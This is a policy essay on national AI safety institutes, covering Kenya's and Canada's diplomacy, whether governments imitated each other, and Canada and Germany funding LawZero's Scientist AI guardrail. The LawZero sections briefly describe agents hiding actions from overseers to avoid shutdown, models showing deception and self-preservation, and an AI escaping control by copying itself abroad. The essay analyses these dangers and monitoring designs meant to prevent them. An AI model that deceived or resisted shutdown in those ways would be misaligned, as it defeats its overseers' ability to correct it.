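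Foreign goodwill is also worth money to Kenya. The strategy acknowledges support from the German development ministry, the European Union, Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British Foreign Office. Three of the four funders come from Network members. Most funding for AI research in Kenya still comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026). Membership could easily repay the cost of the flights if it makes a British or Canadian official slightly more willing to fund a Kenyan laboratory.

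Senator Karen Nyamu's AI Bill, which had its first reading in parliament on 2 April 2026, proposes a regulator. The Parliament of Kenya's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), an official digest, describes an AI Commissioner who would classify systems by risk, audit them, inspect premises, demand information and impose fines. The most serious offences, such as using a high-risk system without assessing it first, would carry up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about US$39,000). That fine is nearly twice the maximum under South Korea's AI law, but trivial for a large developer.

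The digest describes the commissioner's office and an advisory committee but no safety institute. If both the bill and the draft policy go ahead, Kenya will have two bodies that assess high-risk systems. The institute could do the testing and the commissioner the enforcement, but the overlap suggests that Kenya's domestic plans are less settled than its diplomacy. The commissioner's office could also accept grants and donations, so foreign donors might help pay for Kenya's regulator too.

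### What membership has brought Kenya

The table combines Opoku's favourable account of Kenya's technology diplomacy with later events reported by Capital FM and Whitehead (2026) in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*.

| Date | Event | Could Network membership have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Thigo joins the UN's 39-member advisory body on AI | No, the Network did not exist |
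| March 2024 | Kenya co-sponsors the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI | No |
| November 2024 | Kenya helps to found the Network | – |
| December 2025 | The UN Environment Assembly adopts Kenya's resolution on AI and the environment | Perhaps, but the assembly meets in Nairobi |
| September 2026 | Kenya is working on an AI safety declaration with Australia, Britain and others | Quite likely, since both are members |
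| September 2026 | Kenya and Anthropic sign a declaration on responsible AI | Perhaps |

Thigo had a UN post thirteen months before the Network's launch, so Kenya's membership was partly a result of standing it already had. The planned declaration with Australia and Britain is the best evidence that membership has since raised that standing. The British High Commissioner also highlighted Britain's partnership with Kenya on AI safety at a presentation of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to thestandard.ke, but this is weaker evidence because diplomats can offer praise without committing to anything.

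Anthropic signed its declaration days after naming Kenya in a report on threats. Because Anthropic is a company, the agreement doesn't give Kenya diplomatic standing in the strict sense, though it may be more useful to Kenyans than another invitation. Neither the agreement nor the Network appears to have given Kenya early access to a frontier model.

Opoku believes that Kenya has achieved "peer status" in AI governance. Much of the evidence concerns individuals, such as Thigo's two appearances on a list of 100 leading people in government AI. The Global Center on AI Governance notes that Kenya scored only 4.68 out of 100 for government action in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI. The index predates the national strategy, so the score may have risen since. Still, Kenya's international reputation had clearly outpaced its government's domestic work on AI.

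Kenya may also gain from its position in Africa. In *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, Munga (2026) argues that the United States needs partners in African markets and should begin with Kenya. This is one analyst's advice, and Kenya's size and technology industry might have been reason enough for it without the Network.

### Whether lower-income countries remain marginal

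Kenya is the only African member of the Network and the only one that is not a high-income economy. Many African writers and officials see this as part of a wider problem. The governments that decide which AI risks to study tend to pick the ones that worry their own citizens. When lower-income countries are absent, their problems get less attention, and these countries later have to rely on tests and rules designed for others.

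Schwab and colleagues cite research by Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji that documents how international AI governance has sidelined the priorities of the world's poorer majority. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, is an example. Eleven countries from outside the Council helped to negotiate it. Five were Latin American, the others were rich, and none came from Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

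African countries may be underrepresented partly because many of their governments had little expertise to offer. By Opoku's count, only 16 of Africa's 54 countries had launched an AI strategy by July 2025, and more than 30 had no clear plan. But several rich countries built up their expertise by attending the summits, so it seems unfair to require expertise for entry. Africans held six of the 39 seats on the UN advisory body, or 15 per cent, not far below Africa's share of about 19 per cent of the world's population. They are least represented in the small groups that governments form by invitation.

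Kenya's membership gives Africa only partial representation in the Network. Its staff wrote fraud tasks for one of the Network's joint tests, but Kenya has no mandate from the other 53 African countries, and its interests differ from theirs on whether more of them should join. As the only African member, Kenya is valuable to a network that promised to include countries "at all levels of development". If Nigeria, Rwanda and Ghana joined, Africa would be better represented, but Kenya would lose some of that value.

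Other African governments have begun to look for their own approaches. Omelo writes in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini has launched a centre that should reduce African businesses' dependence on outside assessments. Okolo and Raji consider national and regional strategies the most practical remedy. These approaches bring less prestige than membership alongside the United States, but they let African governments set the agenda themselves.

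### South Korea and the Seoul summit

South Korea gained standing on AI safety before it had an institute, by co-hosting the second AI safety summit with Britain in May 2024. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) lists ten countries and the European Union as signatories of the summit statement that led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Officials still cite several texts that bear South Korea's name, including the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul.

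Hosting the summit may well have led South Korea to open its institute six months later, since the country would have looked odd without one after asking other governments to support such bodies. The institute opened too late to have helped South Korea become the host.

The standing South Korea gained from hosting the summit did not help it with every later problem. When it sought access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it had no memorandum with Anthropic, although Japan and Canada, which had not hosted a summit, both did.

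### What Canada's agreements with Britain and South Korea deliver

On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI safety that dates from May 2024. In the Cabinet Office version, their firmest promises are to share more information, using the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports, and to set up regular exchanges on frontier models' capabilities, new risks and test methods. The two governments also intend to work on compatible security standards.

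More than two years after their partnership began, Britain and Canada say only that they will "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement gives no budget or number of joint tests. It credits Canada with research strengths and Britain with expertise in testing, which is a sensible division of labour but also implies that Britain doesn't yet depend on Canada's tests.

The Five Eyes channel could still give Canada test results that the Network cannot. Under Thurnherr's proposal, Britain and America would withhold the results of tests on unreleased models from the Network but might share them with a trusted ally such as Canada, which now has an agreed route for receiving them. However, Canada belonged to the Five Eyes for decades before it had an institute, and its signals intelligence agency could receive the reports. The institute mainly adds people who can understand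 a report on an AI model and have findings to offer in return. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya are outside the alliance, and a bigger institute would not gain them membership.

Canada's institute has also signed a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 8 July 2026). Such a memorandum normally records intentions and isn't binding. Neither institute has Britain's early access to unreleased models, so they have less confidential information to exchange, but they could save each other work by sharing methods, or check each other's tests in Korean and French. The memorandum also illustrates how having an institute gives foreign institutes an obvious partner to sign with.

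### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026 Canada joined a broader but looser group. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) and four civil society organisations.

The signatories' most concrete promise is to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, so that people can compare them. They also committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to following the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. According to BetaKit, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong.

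The wording on the tools for doing this is weaker. A public repository "could" include test protocols and results, and the signatories only recognise that the Network "can" help make results comparable. Each government can presumably decide which findings are sensitive. BetaKit adds that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

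Only two of the Network's ten members, Canada and France, were among the first signatories. The other four governments signed without belonging to the Network in their own right, so Canada did not need its institute to take part. The institute may allow Canada to keep the promise, since a government without evaluators has few findings to publish. Canada could start by publishing the institute's report on OpenAI, which also signed the call.

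### Whether governments copied a fashionable model

A less flattering explanation is that governments imitated their peers, founding institutes without first working out whether they needed them. The political scientist Martha Finnemore described a similar pattern in 1993. She argued that many states, including some with hardly any scientists to coordinate, had set up science-policy bodies because UNESCO taught them that a modern state should have one.

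Mohanty and Bharadwaj report that people were already calling the spread of AI safety institutes the "Bletchley effect" by June 2024. They wanted India to have an institute too, partly for practical reasons such as building expertise and helping companies sell abroad, and partly to keep India involved in the international discussion, including at the next summit. India announced one in January 2025 but was still outside the Network in July 2026, so if the government wanted a seat there, the institute had not been enough to get it one.

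Copying and national need should leave different traces.

| Evidence | If governments copied a fashion | If each government met its own needs |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Institutes appear around summits | Institutes follow local events or advances in AI |
| Names | Followers take the leaders' name and change it when they do | Names reflect local priorities |
| Mandates | Much the same everywhere | Different from country to country |
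| Countries without one | Those outside the leading group | Those with little use for testing |

The timing of the institutes is some evidence of imitation. Eight countries without a frontier developer founded or announced institutes between December 2023 and June 2026. In the same period, governments held summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi and launched the Network in San Francisco. Five of the eight countries (Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France and India) founded or announced their institutes in the same month as one of these events or the month before. Those months make up 8 of the 31 in the period. If the timing were random, about two of the eight institutes would be expected to fall in them, and the probability of five or more would be about 3 per cent.

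That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because a different window would give a different result. Ministers also like to save good news for summits, so the dates may reflect when governments announced their plans more than when they made them. Canada's government proposed the money seven months before it launched the institute, but the proposal still came only a month before the Seoul summit. Germany's decision in June 2026 fits the other explanation better, because it came two months after Anthropic revealed how good Mythos Preview was at finding software vulnerabilities.

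### What happened when the leaders changed their names

In 2025 the two governments that had started the trend of creating AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February. On 3 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose new tasks included guarding against foreign regulation of American technology, according to the blog hey.paris. The Network also dropped "safety" from its name after its December meeting.

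Canada, Singapore, Japan and South Korea kept "safety" in their institutes' names after Britain and America dropped it, which suggests that they were not simply following those two countries. Australia chose the name "AI Safety Institute" in November 2025, nine months after Britain dropped it. Kenya moved closer to the old name, from a "risk and safety institute" in its 2025 strategy to a "Kenya AI Safety Institute" in the 2026 draft. Germany's institute covers both safety and security.

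This is fairly good evidence against close copying of the two leaders. It is weaker evidence against copying in general, because most peer institutes still had "safety" in their names in late 2025. Changing a name also costs money and confuses people, so an institute may keep an old one out of inertia. Inertia can't explain Australia's choice, though, because it was naming its institute for the first time.

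The Network's members accepted a shared name without "safety", though most kept the word in their own institutes' names. hey.paris guesses that they changed the shared name to keep American support. If so, they gave up a word they liked in order to preserve an alliance, as one would expect of governments that value their diplomatic standing. The UK government attributes the change to evolving priorities, which is compatible with this explanation.

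Institutes' mandates are mixed evidence of imitation. Australia's looks partly borrowed, because its early job advertisements listed much the same risks as Britain's (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to reliable information), although Australia has far less money and no frontier developer. The website hey.paris suggests that the institute might be more useful if it tested how models handle Indigenous names, regional accents and Australian rules.

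AI safety institutes in different countries do quite different work under the same label. The Canadian institute funds research on fabricated court evidence, the Korean one helps companies to export, and the Japanese one has published a handbook on appointing chief AI officers. Sociologists of organisations call this decoupling, where an organisation adopts a form that others respect and then does what suits it. Governments may well have copied the idea of an institute and worked out their reasons for having one afterwards.

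### Countries that founded nothing

All eleven signatories of the 2024 Seoul statement except Italy now appear to have an institute or an equivalent office. Brazil, Chile and Nigeria signed the Bletchley declaration but did not join the smaller group that signed in Seoul. Schwab and colleagues found no national evaluation body in any of the three, although all have been drafting AI laws and their residents, like Canadians, use foreign models.

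The need to judge foreign models therefore can't be enough to make a country found an institute. Membership of the leading group predicts institutes much better, as it should if the imitation theory is right. But most of the Seoul signatories are also rich, with universities that train AI specialists and governments that can afford to hire them, so wealth could explain both why they were invited and why they founded institutes. Italy is the most useful exception, since it is rich and was in the group, but one country isn't enough to settle the question.

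The comparison also can't easily distinguish imitation from learning. A government that founds an institute after watching Britain test models successfully is copying Britain, but it has a good reason to. An institute also becomes more useful when other countries have one, because it gains partners for joint tests and for sharing methods. Several governments could therefore found institutes within a few months of each other even if none of them cared about following a trend.

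Later spending suggests that some governments wanted more than to keep up with Washington and London. By mid-2025 "safety" was out of favour in both capitals, yet Japan's government raised its institute's supplementary budget 23-fold that winter, and Australia's announced a new institute. Both acted months before Mythos Preview made AI risks fashionable again.

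## Paying to reduce catastrophic risk for everyone

On 16 September 2026, Canada committed C$150 million and Germany €100 million to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to invent a safer kind of AI. If it succeeds, people in Brazil and Nigeria should benefit about as much as Canadians. Canada's commitment is three times the C$50 million it had promised its own AI safety institute that June. Governments that founded AI safety institutes could copy Britain's, but Canada and Germany had no such model for funding LawZero.

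A government can have a selfish reason to fund AI safety work, because a disaster caused by AI might kill its citizens even if it began abroad. Canada has about 0.5 per cent of the world's population, so if a disaster struck every country equally, research that saved one Canadian would save about 200 people in all. A selfish government might fund that research for the sake of the one Canadian, but an altruistic government would count all 200 lives and should be willing to pay far more.

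A country can address some AI risks without changing anything abroad. Canada, for example, can test whether a chatbot gives people in Toronto the right helpline. But regulating chatbots in Canada can't stop a virus from reaching Toronto if the person who made it used a model in another country.

### Which dangers cross borders

Schwab and colleagues name three serious risks of the newest general-purpose models: real help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. Companies determine these abilities when they train a model, and every product built on that model has them too.

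The three risks differ in how easily they cross borders. A chemical attack mostly harms people near it, while an engineered virus can travel with airline passengers. Hackers can attack a bank from anywhere, but the bank's government can help it repair its software. If an AI agent escaped human control and copied itself onto computers in many countries, no single government could shut it down. Canada therefore has the most reason to pay for prevention abroad when the risk is biological misuse or loss of control, because defences at home would help least against those.

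That gives Canada a reason to want the research done, but not necessarily to pay for it, since it could free-ride on others. At the value of life used earlier for the institute, spending C$150 million breaks even if it saves an expected 15 Canadian lives. It can save lives only if LawZero's method works and other people use it.

### How LawZero's AI should work

LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that led to modern AI. The laboratory began in June 2025 with 15 staff and US$30 million in funding, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025).

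Bengio thinks the danger arises because leading developers train models to imitate people and, increasingly, to act as agents that pursue goals. An agent can pursue almost any goal better if nobody switches it off, so a capable one may learn to hide its actions from people who could shut it down. LawZero cites evidence that current models already show deception and self-preservation.

The alternative is called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes its two main parts. One proposes theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions and estimates how uncertain each answer is. *How to keep AI in check*, an enthusiastic November 2026 essay by Be Giant, adds that the system would have no goals or memory of its own. A system that only predicts should have no reason to lie about its predictions.

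Its first job would be to supervise other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if the probability was above a threshold. Suppose blocking a harmless action costs B, and allowing a harmful one costs H. If the estimated probability of harm is h, blocking is the better choice when

h × H > (1 − h) × B, or h > B / (B + H).

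If an agent is about to pay a $20,000 invoice and wrongly stopping it would cost $10 in delay, stopping it is worthwhile when the chance of losing the money is above about 1 in 2,000. LawZero could check estimates of that size against thousands of past payments. But if the action might help start an epidemic costing $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 1 in 100 billion, and nobody has seen enough epidemics to check an estimate that small. The method is therefore harder to test on the catastrophes that would justify the public money than on ordinary harms.

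LawZero hopes to make up for this with mathematics. On 2 July 2026 it published a formal safety case for Scientist AI, which it announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The mathematical argument depends on its assumptions, and LawZero would still have to show that a real network, trained on limited data, meets them.

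Even an AI without goals could become part of an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to raise a company's profits and carry out each answer. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that companies will prefer agents because they are more useful than systems that only answer questions. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail partly avoids this problem, since companies could keep their agents. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so nobody outside it can yet judge how well the guardrail performs.

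### The terms of the grants

The headline of LawZero's announcement, LawZero (2026), describes a commitment of "up to" C$300 million, so the two governments may pay less. Press accounts give no payment schedule or conditions, such as results LawZero must achieve before it gets the next instalment.

The German half of the money will pay for research and development at LawZero's new German site, according to the digital ministry in Berlin, quoted in Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will also hire more scientists and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the Canadian data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

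The grants are large for LawZero. At the rate Bengio first expected to spend, C$300 million would last nearly eleven years, so LawZero presumably intends to grow quickly. But that amount is tiny for the AI industry, less than a two-thousandth of what Leicht thinks a joint frontier model would cost. LawZero can't hope to outbuild OpenAI or Google, so its work will matter mainly if it can be used to supervise their models or if they copy its methods.

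### What the ministers said

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that investing in "homegrown innovation" would strengthen the country's sovereign AI capacity and ensure that the next generation of AI was built "on Canadian terms". Before the grant, he had argued that safety research must keep up with capability and that Canada needs its own infrastructure for it, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*.

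When asked on the day of the announcement whether AI poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, Solomon replied, "We take all the risks seriously," according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). His answer was surprising because the minister had just funded a laboratory whose founder is known for warning about that risk. Solomon may have accepted the argument but not wanted to alarm people the government is encouraging to use AI.

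Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, came closer to giving catastrophe as a reason when he called LawZero's work an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents". Two weeks earlier, after incidents involving agents, he had said that the risks were real and asked for international supervision like that of nuclear power, according to *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026).

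Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, also wanted international action and proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. His proposal is consistent with worry about a global disaster, but proposing a board costs almost nothing.

The grants grew out of an industrial partnership. In December 2025 the two countries agreed to form a digital alliance. *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (Government of Canada, 2025) describes the alliance's aims as digital sovereignty and "commercial champions" that could compete globally. Two months later the governments signed an AI declaration that listed work with LawZero as a possible area of cooperation. They also launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign technology (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany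 sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

The grants came a week after Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. These warnings probably made the grants easier to defend, but they can't be why the governments first took an interest in LawZero.

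### How much of the money serves national ends

Germany is paying for work in Germany, and some of the computing will come from Canadian companies. A government that cared only about preventing a catastrophe would want the best researchers and the cheapest suitable computers, wherever they were. The European Space Agency similarly gives its members contracts roughly in proportion to what they pay. Such rules make joint projects less efficient, but without them some members might not pay at all.

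The equal split between the two governments is also hard to explain by exposure to the risk alone. Germany has about twice as many people to protect as Canada, so it should value the same reduction in risk about twice as highly. Yet Canada is paying about C$3.60 per resident and Germany the equivalent of C$1.80. Canada may be willing to pay more per person because it has LawZero's headquarters and will get new computing infrastructure. But an equal split is also the easiest bargain to strike, so it is only modest evidence of national motives.

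The national benefits may be smaller than they look:

- **Jobs.** Good AI researchers rarely lack work, so hiring them at LawZero mostly moves them from one employer to another. The country gains only if they would otherwise have left or stayed away.
- **Talent.** Bengio already lived and taught in Montreal, but the money may keep younger colleagues there, and Berlin gets a research group that it would not otherwise have had.
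- **A domestic supplier.** LawZero could one day sell or license a guardrail to hospitals and banks. It has no product yet, and as a non-profit it may prefer to give the method away.
- **Independence from American companies.** A guardrail for Claude or Gemini is useful only while Canadians can use Claude or Gemini. If the US government cut off access again, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June, Canadians would have a supervisor with nothing to supervise.

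LawZero also hopes to use Scientist AI directly for scientific research, including drug discovery, which would bring Canada closer to having its own AI supplier.

The grants create a risk for LawZero too. It chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from market and government pressures, which it thinks can compromise safety. Two governments have now promised it about seven times what its founding donors gave. If ministers want a commercial success before an election, LawZero will find it harder to spend another three years checking its mathematics.

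The C$150 million can't usefully be divided into a national part and a global part, because a researcher whose salary it pays in Montreal can develop a method that protects people in Nairobi. It matters more whether Canada would have paid without the local benefits. Canada's earlier C$1 million for the British-led Alignment Project also went to researchers in Canada, so neither grant shows that it would. But ministers who wanted only jobs and computing could have funded a more ordinary AI company with customers and a product, so the choice of LawZero makes most sense if somebody in government took its warnings at least partly seriously.

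Germany's contribution also weakens the case for free-riding. Solomon said no country could take on such a project alone. If each government agreed to pay only because the other did, each Canadian dollar led to two dollars of research that would not have been funded if Canada had stayed out.

### Doubts about paying for distant risks

Public critics at the time objected more to talk of extinction than to the grants. On a panel with Solomon that day, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, attacked people who put the chance of human extinction at, say, 10 per cent. He called such figures a "gut vibe check" and wanted policy to be based on existing technology and what people can foresee in the near future.

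Nobody has measured this probability, as Gomez says, so a government has to guess whether or not it pays. One that refuses is guessing that the chance is too small to matter, and it can't avoid guessing by waiting for data on a disaster that has not happened. Gomez's point is stronger as a warning against false precision, which applies equally to any claim about how much LawZero will reduce the risk. Gomez also runs a company that sells AI and might lose business if customers became afraid of it.

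Germany's digital ministry, which was providing the funding, raised a more practical doubt. In an interview with the Berlin broadcaster rbb (2026) the day after the announcement, Thomas Jarzombek, a junior minister at the ministry, played down hopes of simple solutions to the dangers of AI. His caution is sensible for research at this stage, and it suggests that the German government sees LawZero as one bet among several.

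### What the institutes themselves study

If countries funded AI safety institutes mainly because they feared a global disaster, much of the institutes' research should concern biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. Among countries without a frontier developer, only Canada's grants are public in enough detail to estimate, even roughly, how much of the research concerns these risks.

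By March 2026 the Canadian institute's research programme at CIFAR had awarded about C$4.4 million. The clearest spending on catastrophic risk is the C$1 million, or 23 per cent, that went to the Alignment Project. Another C$1 million went to ten one-year projects of C$100,000 each (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The share would be 45 per cent if all ten concerned catastrophic risk, which is unlikely. The rest went to social science and to two larger projects, apparently those on fabricated court evidence and bias against dialects.

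A quarter to nearly a half is a substantial share, but the sums are small. The grant to LawZero is at least 75 times as large as the total CIFAR had awarded for catastrophic risk by then. The estimate also leaves out the National Research Council's projects, some of which deal with autonomous agents.

No comparable figures exist for Singapore, Japan or South Korea. Singapore's research agenda and voluntary testing framework both cover some catastrophic dangers, but the known work of the Japanese and South Korean institutes is mostly guidance for companies and tests for domestic developers and public bodies.

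The 2025 joint tests of chatbots and agents covered eight kinds of risk, of which only cybersecurity could clearly involve a disaster across borders. The jailbreaking tests were also relevant, because a terrorist would need to get past a model's safeguards, but most of the tests dealt with everyday harms.

Published work may understate how much the institutes do on catastrophic risk, since they have good reason to keep secret their tests of whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Still, Canada has put most of its money for reducing catastrophic risk into LawZero, a laboratory outside its institute. A government can fund work to reduce catastrophic risk without an institute, though it may need one to check whether LawZero's claims are true.

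### Whether frontier developers would use the results

Even excellent research from LawZero would protect nobody if the companies that build the most capable models ignored it. Those companies have their own safety teams and far more computing power than LawZero. They may also be reluctant to install a guardrail that slows their agents or blocks useful actions by mistake. Canada and Germany can't easily force them to install one, and the US president, Donald Trump, has dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax.

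The usual reply is that anyone can adopt a published method, whatever country paid for it. For example, in 2014 Bengio and two co-authors published a technique called attention, which helped translation software focus on the most relevant words in a sentence. Nearly every large language model now uses a version of it, including those of the American companies that LawZero wants to supervise.

But attention made models more capable, so developers had a commercial reason to use it. A better comparison may be encryption, which also protects people but makes systems somewhat slower. In 2001 the US government made a cipher by two Belgian cryptographers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, its national standard, and companies around the world now use it. The cipher was open to everyone, but US approval did much to spread it, and LawZero can't count on similar help from the US government.

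A guardrail has one advantage over a new training method, which is that an agent's users could install it without the developer's help. How much this would reduce the risk depends on who runs the model.

| Danger | Who would have to use the guardrail | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A company's purchased agent takes harmful actions | The company that uses it | Delay, cost and wrongly blocked actions |
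| A terrorist asks a commercial chatbot for help with a virus | The chatbot's provider | The provider must accept the cost |
| A hacker runs an open-weight model on private computers | The hacker | The hacker has no reason to |
| An unreleased model escapes control during testing | The frontier developer | Outsiders have no access to the model |

The guardrail would be easiest to introduce in the first case, but that case is also the least likely to lead to a global disaster. In the last case, LawZero would depend entirely on the developer. The objection is therefore strongest for the dangers that give Canadians a reason to pay for safety abroad.

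LawZero may find users even among frontier developers. An agent that deceives its owner is a poor product, and a company that has lost control of one may want outside help. If Scientist AI made more reliable predictions than ordinary models, developers would also have a commercial reason to adopt it, as they had with the attention mechanism. This would create a new danger, because they could use the better predictions to build more capable agents without the guardrail.

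Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that LawZero's method works, and a 1 in 5 chance that the main developers adopt it if it does. The chance of success is then 1 in 50. Doubling the chance that the method works would take better science, but doubling the chance of adoption might take only a law or a few large customers. Canada has done less about adoption. Its national strategy aims for 250,000 jobs and a national supercomputer by 2031 but has no concrete timetable for safety regulation (Stan, 2026, *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*). If the guardrail works, Canada and Germany could begin by requiring it for the AI agents that their own ministries buy.
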